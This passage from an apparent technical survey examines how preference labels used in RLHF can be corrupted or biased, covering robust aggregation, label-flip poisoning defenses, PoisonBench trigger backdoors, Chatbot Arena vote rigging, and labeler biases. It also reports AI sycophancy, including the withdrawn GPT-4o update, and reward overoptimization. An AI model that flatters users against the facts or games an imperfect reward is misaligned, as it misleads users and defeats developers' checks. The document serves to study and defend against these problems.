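The ceiling is 2.94 for a chance of 5%, 2.20 for 10% and 1.39 for 20%. A thousand correct answers to golden questions don't raise it much, because a labeler who plans to lie about one topic can answer honestly on all the others.

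The cap makes sense only if the best labeler is more likely to be targeted than the others. If each of the five had a 10% chance of turning hostile on any question, accuracy would fall to 0.81 for the best labeler and 0.54 for the others, and the best rule would still follow the best labeler alone. But an attacker who wants to bribe a labeler or steal an account has good reason to pick the one with the most weight. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors are clustered. A hostile labeler who decides every question makes every answer wrong until someone notices, which is worse for training than the same number of scattered mistakes. A developer worried about this should set the cap lower than these averages suggest.

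### The share of bad reports a rule can survive

Statisticians measure robustness by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad reports that can push a result as far as an attacker likes. A single bad report is enough to break down an average. If 99 labelers score a response at 5 and one enters 5,000, the average is about 55, while the median is still 5. The median does not break down until half the reports are bad. An average is much safer on a form that accepts only scores from 0 to 10, since the same labeler could then raise it by at most 0.05.

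If everyone is honest and scores follow a bell curve around the right value, the median needs about 57% more scores than the average to be equally precise. A trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest tenth of the scores, needs only about 6% more, but it becomes unreliable when more than a tenth of the scores are bad.

A preference label has only two possible values, so the median is the majority choice. It withstands almost 50% bad labels only if the honest labelers all agree. If 60 of 100 honest labelers prefer one answer, changing ten labels produces a tie, and if the split is 51 to 49, changing one label does. The breakdown point is therefore a poor measure of robustness for close comparisons, where the developer most needs people's judgments.

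### Limiting what one person can change

The median also fails when few people have scored an item, as is usual on sites with millions of items. If the only person who has scored a video is malicious, their score is the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that removing any one person's scores change the result for each item by at most $L$, a property called *L-Lipschitz resilience*. $F$ malicious people can then move a result by at most $F \times L$, even if nobody else scored the item.

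Neither the average nor the median meets this requirement. Allouah and colleagues propose two replacements that do. The *quadratically regularized median* is the value of $z$ that minimizes

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is person $n$'s score. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The term in front pulls the result toward zero, and each score pulls against it with the same limited force, however extreme the score is. With $L = 0.1$, a single score of 1,000 gives a result of 0.1. Once many people have taken part, the result is hard to move. If 30 honest people give an item a score of 1 and 20 attackers give it −1, the result is still 1, and each additional attacker lowers it by 0.1.

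This protection also limits the influence of honest people on items that few of them have scored. If everyone gives an item a score of 1, the result is only 0.2 with two people, and it takes ten people to reach 1.

The other replacement, the *Lipschitz-robustified mean*, avoids this drawback once enough people take part. It centers a window on a regularized median, extending $Ln/4$ to each side, where $n$ is the number of scores. It moves any score outside the window to the nearest edge, then averages. The window is $Ln/2$ wide and each score counts for $1/n$ of the average, so moving one score from edge to edge changes the result by $L/2$. The rest of the allowance covers the shift in the window when someone joins or leaves. Because the window widens as people join, it eventually contains every honest score. If honest scores lie between −1 and 1 and $L = 0.1$, the result equals the ordinary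 average with 80 or more people.

People also use scales differently, which matters when each person scores only a few items. Suppose four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Some people see the first three and others the last three. If the developer rescales everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, the third item gets the top score from people who never saw the fourth. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, estimates how to convert one person's scale to another's from the items that both have scored. It combines these conversions using the robustified mean, then takes the regularized median of the converted scores.

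Mehestan comes with a guarantee called *sparse unanimity*. If people agree on the underlying scores and differ only in their scales and in which items they scored, the method recovers those scores, up to a common scale, once more than

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest difference between two items}}{\text{smallest nonzero difference}}\right)^2$$

people have scored each item. Any two people must also have at least two items in common that each of them scored differently. For the four items above and $L = 0.1$, the formula gives 1,280 people per item, and halving $L$ doubles that number. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether every method has to pay this price. They also conjecture that no method with a limit of this kind can always recover what a mere majority agrees on.

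Simulations with 150 voters and 300 items measured how closely Mehestan's results correlated with the true scores. With no malicious voters, setting the limit $L$ to 0.1 lowered the correlation only slightly. Other simulations added malicious voters, who all submitted the same set of random scores covering every item, while each honest voter scored about 8% of the items. Mehestan did poorly without a limit and tolerated the attack better with $L = 0.1$. When honest scores were very scarce, stretching each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 and taking the median beat Mehestan, because too few pairs of voters had scored the same items. The honest voters in these simulations agreed perfectly about the items, so the results don't show how the limit affects voters who sincerely disagree.

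### Fake accounts and Community Notes

Limiting each account's influence doesn't stop a person with many accounts from having more. With $L = 0.1$, ten fake accounts can move a score by 1. Allouah and colleagues mention that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. A company that hires contractors can check who they are before paying them. Chatbot providers and public voting sites know much less about the people whose clicks they collect, so how well the limit protects them depends on how well they detect duplicate accounts.

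Community Notes reduces the value of extra accounts by requiring agreement among raters who usually disagree. Its model of a rating, written as a formula, is

$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity, $i_n$ is the quality score that decides whether the note appears, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that usually resembles political left and right. The algorithm learns these positions from the ratings themselves. The fitting procedure penalizes high quality scores more heavily than strong slants, so it credits a note with quality mainly when slant can't explain the ratings.

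Suppose a misleading note favors the left. Five hundred accounts on the left rate it +1 and 20 on the right rate it −1, so the average rating is 0.92. If the two groups are equally far from the center, and we leave out the penalties and differences in generosity, the quality score is the midpoint of the two groups' averages, which is zero. Adding 5,000 more accounts on the left leaves it at zero. An attacker would do better with 20 accounts that the algorithm places on the right. If they rate the note +1, the right's average rises to 0 and the quality score to 0.5. But the algorithm will place these accounts on the right only after they rate many other notes the way people on the right do, which takes time and helps notes the attacker may dislike.

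The same 20 accounts could also block a good note. If every honest rater gives it +1 and the 20 accounts give it −1, its quality score falls from 1 to 0.5. The system is therefore most vulnerable on the side with fewer active raters. X publishes its ratings and code, so outsiders can look for such groups, but attackers can also use the data to test attacks in advance.

Requiring agreement from both sides also hinders honest raters. An accurate note won't appear if one side rejects it for partisan reasons, and a note on an urgent subject has to wait for raters from both sides. These drawbacks are acceptable for a public label on somebody's post, where a false note does more harm than a missing one. Withholding a verdict is less useful to a developer ranking two answers, who has to pick one either way.

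### Training losses that allow for flipped labels

Other defenses leave the labels unchanged and change how the reward model or policy learns from them. Suppose a developer expects a share $\varepsilon$ of labels to be flipped, meaning that the worse answer is marked as better. There are three common ways to account for this.

*Smoothing* gives a weight of $\varepsilon$ to the opposite of each label. If $\ell$ is the usual loss for the label as given and $\ell'$ is the loss for the opposite label, the smoothed loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell + \varepsilon \ell'$. The smoothed version of direct preference optimization (DPO) is called conservative DPO, or cDPO.

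*Correction* works backward from the labels to what they would have been without random flips. Its loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. The DPO version, rDPO, comes from a 2024 paper by Chowdhury and coauthors.

*Trimming* leaves out the labels that fit worst. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward function to all the data, sets aside the share $\varepsilon$ of labels that are least probable under it, and refits to the rest. It then repeats the last two steps, choosing afresh from all the labels each time, until the fit stops improving.

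The table applies all three methods to the earlier example, in which 82 of 100 labelers prefer the answer that names Ramaphosa. The gap between the two answers' scores should be 1.52. Each method assumes that 10% of labels are wrong. In the last column, all the flips go against the Ramaphosa answer.

| Method | No flips (82–18) | 10% flipped at random (about 76–24) | Ten flipped against Ramaphosa (72–28) |
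|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Smoothing | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Correction | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| Trimming | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.39 |

Correction recovers the exact gap when the flips are random and the developer has guessed their rate correctly. Trimming comes closest when all the flips favor the same answer. On clean labels, however, both methods exaggerate the majority's preference. Trimming discards ten of the 18 sincere votes for the other answer as errors, so the reward model predicts 91% agreement instead of 82%.

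Smoothing looks worst in the table because each pair there has 100 labels. Many datasets have only one label per pair, and the ordinary loss then keeps falling however wide the gap between the two scores becomes. With smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, which limits how far one wrong label can push the scores.

Correction also makes the estimates noisier because it divides by $1-2\varepsilon$. To get the same precision, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong and about six times as many when 30% are.

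*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compares such methods on language models as the share of flipped labels grows. Ordinary DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, lost performance fastest, while cDPO, rDPO and ROPO were moderately robust. In these tests, the chance of a flip depended on features of the comparison, such as the lengths of the answers, whereas smoothing and correction use one error rate for all comparisons. The paper's own method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate chance for each comparison. The paper reports that FA-DPO clearly distinguished flipped from unflipped labels and kept its performance on clean data. But flips that depend on length may be sincere preferences for shorter answers, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell.

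### Removing the comparisons that could do most damage

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than random error, and may choose labels that don't look unusual. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) don't try to identify the false labels. They study a simplified policy in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of the text. Flipping the label on a comparison changes that comparison's effect on training by an amount that depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. The developer can calculate this amount in advance for every comparison, without knowing which labels are false.

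Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons for which a flip could do most damage, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. With $N$ comparisons in all, an attacker who flips up to $K$ of the remaining labels can shift the average training step by at most

$$\frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest damage that one remaining flip could do. The cost on clean data is a separate term in their bound, and it grows roughly in proportion to $K/N$. That cost is considerable because comparisons between very different answers, which Trim-K removes first, are often the most informative ones.

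Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical, to measure how far each trained policy was from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. In one test, they flipped the labels that could do the most damage. The divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This test is close to the best case for Trim-K, since it removes the comparisons that had been altered.

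The methods helped much less against an attack that steered the policy toward a chosen target. With a penalty for drifting from the starting weights and no trimming, the distance was 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced it by 9%, to 0.118, and adding Soft-Trim-K instead reduced it by 5%, to 0.123.

Yang and colleagues present the 30% figure as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. When they flipped fewer labels, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit of the defense. A developer therefore has to guess $K$ well, because the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, and the developer discards more honest labels than necessary if it is too high. The main experiments used weights on 384 text features, so they are weak evidence about a full language model.

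### Guarantees when a fraction of the data is corrupt

Mandal and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a policy can lose when an attacker may change any share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, both responses and labels. They fit the reward by trimming, then train the policy with a method that also tolerates corrupt data. In two of their three results, they also consider every reward that fits the data almost as well and choose a policy that does well under the least favorable one.

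The guarantee depends on what the comparisons cover:

- If the comparisons vary in every direction that the features allow, the loss is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$. The precise factor is $\varepsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}$.
- If they only cover the behavior of the policy that the developer hopes to match, the loss grows with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.
- Under a different condition on how well they cover the best policy, and with a training method that also reports that policy's average features, the loss grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

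With 1% of the data corrupt, these factors are about 0.09, 0.32 and 0.10. Halving the corrupt fraction lowers $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ by 29% but $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ by only 16%, so cleaning the data improves the weakest guarantee slowly.

All three bounds also contain factors that grow with the number of features, $d$. The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ bound has a factor of $d^{3/2}$, or about 250,000 for 4,000 features. The almost proportional bound requires coverage at least five times as large as $\varepsilon$. With 4,000 features of normal size, coverage can't exceed about 0.001, so at most one comparison in 5,000 may be corrupt. One hostile contractor among the 40 or so who worked on OpenAI's instruction-following models would have supplied about one label in 40, far above that limit. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, and leave fine-tuning large language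 models to future work. Their results are better read as showing which kinds of data make robustness possible than as giving a safety margin for a chatbot.

A fixed share of corrupt data is a poor description of labelers who are all slightly off. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study $M$ sources, which may be people or automated graders, that each label one comparison per round for $K$ rounds. An ideal labeler would prefer the first response with some probability, and each source has a probability of its own. The differences may change over time, but for each source they add up to at most $\omega$ over all the rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policy's total shortfall from the best policy is at most

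$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

They also prove that no method can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms.

With 100 sources, 10,000 rounds and each source off by one percentage point on average, $\omega$ is 100, the first term is 10, and the bound is 110. Quadrupling the number of sources halves the first term but leaves $\omega$ at 100, because adding sources doesn't help if they all err in the same direction.

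Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the shortfall from pooling grows with $\omega\sqrt{K}$. Here that is 10,000, the most any method could lose. Pooling treats a small bias as evidence, and the policy then keeps exploiting it. Their algorithm gives less weight to the kinds of comparison whose estimates are still uncertain, where a few biased labels would have the most influence. When the sources are nearly unbiased, the weights stay close to 1, so the weighting does little harm on clean data.

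The bound protects against many sources with small biases, but not against one malicious source, because every source has to stay within $\omega$. A source that is off by 50 percentage points in every round would raise $\omega$ to 5,000.

### How many altered labels or votes change the result

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured how altered preference data affected 22 language models, using two types of attack in eight scenarios. The effect rose log-linearly, rather than proportionally, with the share of altered data. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and the effect of size varied between model families. Some attacks tie the unwanted behavior to a trigger, a cue in the prompt that sets it off. The attacks' effect spread to triggers that weren't in the altered data, so a developer who tests for one known trigger may miss others. A model can also seem normal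 when no trigger is present, in which case ordinary quality checks won't reveal the problem.

Public rankings are easier to study because past votes are available. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated rigging by adding votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation, a small model rose 15 places after about 27,000 rigged votes were added, which is under 2% of the total. It rose only one place when the same number of new votes followed the normal pattern. Earlier research had estimated that moving up one place would take more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

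A ranking can also be fragile without any attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a handful of votes can change which models rank at the top. It calls a ranking *top-k robust at level α* if removing a share $\alpha$ of the votes, whichever votes they are, would not change which models are in the top $k$. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimate which votes matter most to the order of two models near the cutoff, remove them, refit the Bradley–Terry scores and check whether the order has changed.

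Close contests explain much of this. If two models have been compared 10,000 times and one has won 5,010, removing 21 of its wins reverses their order. A few tired or careless voters could be enough to do this, so a one-place difference in such a ranking is weak evidence that one model is better. Reversing a nearly tied comparison hardly changes the scores, though, so it should have little effect on how a trained model answers unless training magnifies the gap.

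Min and colleagues described the threat in September 2024 to the site's operators, who already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns and discarded votes when an answer revealed which model had written it. The researchers tested several defenses and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. For example, a daily limit on votes from each internet address is a serious obstacle to someone who needs 10,000 votes to gain a place, but a much smaller one if a few hundred votes are enough.

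## What honest preference labels fail to measure

Aggregated labels can be wrong even when every labeler reads both answers carefully and reports an honest reaction. An honest reaction isn't always a preference, and people sometimes prefer the worse answer. Paying for honesty doesn't fix either problem, because these labelers are already honest.

### Answers without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave answers that were barely related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think preference labels contain many non-attitudes, and their paper *Position* argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. For example, one person in the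 PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Non-attitudes would do limited harm if they produced random answers. In the earlier example, 82% of labelers prefer the answer that names Ramaphosa. If 30% of labelers instead had no view and guessed, the figure would fall to 72%, and the fitted gap between the two answers' scores would shrink from 1.52 to 0.96 without changing their order. As with careless labelers, those with no view would do more harm if they followed a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer.

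A form that requires a choice hides the cases where labelers can't judge. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. A labeling form could offer a "can't judge" option, as long as the company doesn't penalize labelers for using it.

### Preferences made up on the spot

People also form preferences while they are answering, which are called *constructed preferences*. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that someone may choose A over B when asked to pick one, but give B the higher number when asked to rate both. Similarly, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference rests on something the person cares about, but what comes to mind depends on the occasion. A PRISM user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same noncommittal reply 87 once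 and 54 another time. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive.

The Bradley–Terry model can handle some variation in a labeler's choices. A labeler who would choose A in 75% of the situations where the question might come up has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it is defensible. Training on a choice is harder to defend when the choice depends on the wording of the question or the order of the answers. If every labeler sees the same wording, its effect doesn't cancel out when their labels are combined.

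*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a video shown beforehand shifted people's preferences. Participants compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving, both legal. Before this, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Those who saw the crashes favored cautious clips more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

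Dandekar and colleagues regard this shift as reasonable. A fast route along a cliff edge suits only a skilled driver, so a sensible labeler considers who will be driving. In a simulated grid with cliffs, they generated labels from different beliefs about how often the trained agent would act at random. When the agent never acted at random, labels based on that correct belief led to an average return of 7.9, while labels based on the belief that it did so half the time led to 3.5. When the agent did act at random half the time, labels based on the correct belief led to −7.4, while labels based on the belief that it never did led to −8.5. An honest label can therefore mislead training if the labeler misjudges what the model can do. The researchers suggest showing labelers representative examples of the current model's behavior, but warn that a company could also select examples to steer the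 labels.

### One instruction, several meanings

Labelers are usually instructed to choose the more helpful answer. If a user has just lost their job, one labeler might take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the answer that explains unemployment benefits, while another might take it to mean emotionally supportive and choose the sympathetic one. They might agree completely about what this user needs and still give opposite labels because they answered different questions. Psychologists who design tests call this a failure of *measurement invariance*.

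A reward model can't distinguish labelers who want different things from labelers who read the instruction differently. If labelers want different things, the developer might train a model that adapts to each user, but if they read the instruction differently, the developer should rewrite it, for example by asking separately whether each answer is accurate, complete and kind.

Giving a labeler the same comparison twice doesn't reveal whether they understood the question as intended, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same label both times. Developers can interview labelers about how they understood the question, or use differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method that looks for questions that work differently in different groups.

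### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets by counting pairs of scores from the same person that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 136 such differences among 683 pairs of near-duplicates (20%). Only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, and different answers may deserve different scores. Under the strictest test, which required the same answer, model and prompt, 44 cases remained, with an average difference of 35 points.

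The researchers judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four signs of confusion or inattention, and one a real but unsettled view. This sorting is partly circular, because they assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting and so counted every inconsistent score for one as a non-attitude. PRISM users score several models' answers side by side, so the reply to "Hello" might have scored 10 because a better one appeared next to it. We also can't turn the 44 cases into a rate without knowing how many identical repeats received matching scores.

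The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. On the three pairs they judged to be the same request in different words, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

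In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty to a cat. People rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 8% of the time. There were only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which were equivalent. The results suggest that most people are fairly consistent about harm, but that a substantial minority of individual ratings depend on wording.

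### Removing the inconsistent labelers

A developer might respond by dropping the least consistent labelers. According to the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, doing this in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but both figures overstate what the analysis found.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of labelers and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half raises it by about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five labelers and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%),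 and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The two counts add up to about 18.6% of the prompts, but neither way of filtering changes that many verdicts on its own.

Even 11% is a large share for a decision that looks like routine data cleaning. The share would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the verdict.

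Such a filter may remove people with unusual but real views. Less consistent labelers rated prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average rating, so the filter mostly removes people with a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency barely depends on demographic, political or psychological traits, so the filter doesn't target any identifiable group. But these traits are also poor predictors of people's views of harm. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal labelers gave lower ratings, yet traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. A filter can therefore remove people who share a view of harm without changing the mix of groups.

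The way Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency for this analysis makes the objection stronger. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each labeler and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated

$$\frac{\text{variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of prompts the labeler rated}}$$

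The filter can remove labelers for distinguishing between harmless and dangerous prompts on the same subject, even though Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that differ in this way. A labeler who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 10 to every prompt about money has a ratio of zero, which counts as perfectly consistent. Another labeler gives 10 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods, and makes similar distinctions on every other theme. Their ratio is close to 1, which is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences, so the filter would remove them even though their ratings are more useful. Labelers who react to the topic alone will also give high ratings to mild questions about alarming subjects, which could explain why the "consistent" labelers saw more harm.

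Repeating questions, as Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed, is fairer to people with unusual but firm views. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering or weighting labelers by consistency improves a reward model.

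### Do labelers like flattery?

A firm preference can be a poor guide to quality. Language models often tell users what they want to hear, a behavior called *sycophancy*. A common explanation is that labelers prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their labels teaches the model to agree.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains choices by crowdworkers who were asked to imagine they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users. Community Alignment was collected from people in five countries to study differences in values. An AI grader identified the claims users had made, judged whether each was valid, and rated every response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader agreed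 with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| A valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
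| A contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| An invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| A contested claim about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| An unsupported belief about themselves | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Labelers prefer responses that agree with the user, but only slightly, and often in cases where the user was right. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, they also tended to prefer agreement when the user's claim was doubtful or wrong, whereas in Community Alignment they often preferred the response that disagreed. This is evidence against the explanation that people simply like flattery, because we would then expect a clear preference for agreement in all three datasets, especially when the user was wrong.

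The results also suggest that part of voters' apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when they are right. In 10.9% of all Chatbot Arena comparisons, voters preferred a response that wrongly endorsed the user's claim over one that did not. They made the opposite choice in 8.8%, a difference of two points. They preferred a response that wrongly challenged the user over one that did not in 2.2% of all comparisons and made the opposite choice in 6.3%, a difference of four points in the other direction.

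The datasets differ in several ways, so it's hard to say why their results conflict. Arena voters often judge replies to their own claims, and more of them signal that they don't want to be contradicted. Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and self-image. Its design may also have encouraged people to think about what a good answer would be, instead of which one they liked. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy by changing which people it asks and how it asks them.

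Even reasonable labels can mislead a reward model. If most users' claims in a dataset are correct, the agreeable answer is usually the better one, and the model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest checking the labels separately for valid and invalid claims and rebalancing them before training. They didn't train a model on the human labels, so their study doesn't show how much sycophancy such labels produce.

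Training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong preference in the policy. The Arena split of 10.9 to 8.8 corresponds to a gap of about 0.21 in Bradley–Terry scores. If two answers differed only in this respect, training with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the wrongly agreeable answer over the other by about 8.5. The Community Alignment split of 6.6 to 6.5 would multiply them by only about 1.2.

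### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' clicks. OpenAI said that the update weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company blamed the combination of changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed on their own.

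According to the same account, the update's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried it in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Users' approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to justify releasing it. Approval in trials is a weak check on a model trained on approval, because someone who enjoys being flattered will probably approve of it both times.

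Sycophancy can come from the prompt as well as from preference labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 trained models a short profile of the user just before a question, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Without further training, the models' rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points.

### Why more labelers don't remove a shared bias

Collecting more labels helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose each labeler's score for an answer equals its true quality, plus a bias $b$ that everyone shares, plus an individual error with standard deviation $s$. If the individual errors are independent, the average of $n$ scores has an expected squared error of

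$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Adding labelers reduces the error from individual variation but not the bias that labelers share. For example, if individual errors on a ten-point scale are independent with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone overrates flattering answers by half a point, the two sources contribute equally to the error in a flattering answer's average rating when there are 16 labelers. The typical error is then 0.71 points. It falls to 0.54 with 100 labelers and 0.50 with 10,000, but it can't fall below half a point however many labelers are added.

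When people vote between two answers, adding voters can make the result worse. If each labeler has a 45% chance of choosing an accurate answer over a flattering one, the majority of 11 independent labelers chooses the accurate answer 37% of the time, compared with 16% for 101 labelers and less than 0.1% for 1,001. The developer would see a large, stable majority and might take it as strong evidence. As with the ten labelers who relied on the same website, accuracy weights based on agreement would make the error worse, and the developer needs an outside check.

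### Training too hard against an imperfect score

Training pushes a policy toward the answers that score highest, including those that score well only because the reward model is wrong. If one in 1,000 possible responses is worthless but mistakenly gets the top score, a developer who generates ten responses and keeps the best-scoring one will pick a worthless response about 1% of the time. Choosing from 100 responses raises this to about 10%, and choosing from 1,000 raises it to about 63%. At first, choosing from more responses mostly yields better answers, but eventually it mostly yields answers the reward model has scored too highly. Training past this point is called *overoptimization*.

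Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. It would have been too expensive to ask people about every stage of training, so they used a large reward model in their place and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed these curves:

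$$d\,(\alpha - \beta' d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta' \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ responses and keeping the one that scores highest. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model and the method, and $\beta'$ is not the drift penalty. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$. Larger reward models and more labels raised the curves but didn't remove the decline. In these experiments the drift penalty worked much like stopping early, since it didn't improve the true score for the same amount of drift.

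In a more recent experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a bias grew during training. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained copies of a three-billion-parameter language model on scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria for one of these values. The criteria for supportiveness favored responses that validate the user's views and penalized those that challenge them. They trained other copies on criteria for the opposite values. After 10 training steps, models trained on the chosen values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. The difference was 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. However, the final rate for the chosen values was only two points above that of a model trained with a neutral judge, and 20 randomly selected values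 had effects in both directions.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that general preference models can be easier to exploit than ordinary reward models. General preference models, which Nash learning uses, predict which of two responses a labeler will prefer without scoring either one. They can represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) but may need more labels to become accurate.

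Their example has $K$ responses to one prompt and $n$ labels for each pair. The true chance that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ is $\frac{1}{2} + r_i - r_j$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the responses' true rewards. The general model estimates each pair from its own $n$ labels. The reward model estimates each response's reward from all $K-1$ comparisons that include it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in any predicted preference is at most

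$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \ \text{ (general)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \ \text{ (reward)}$$

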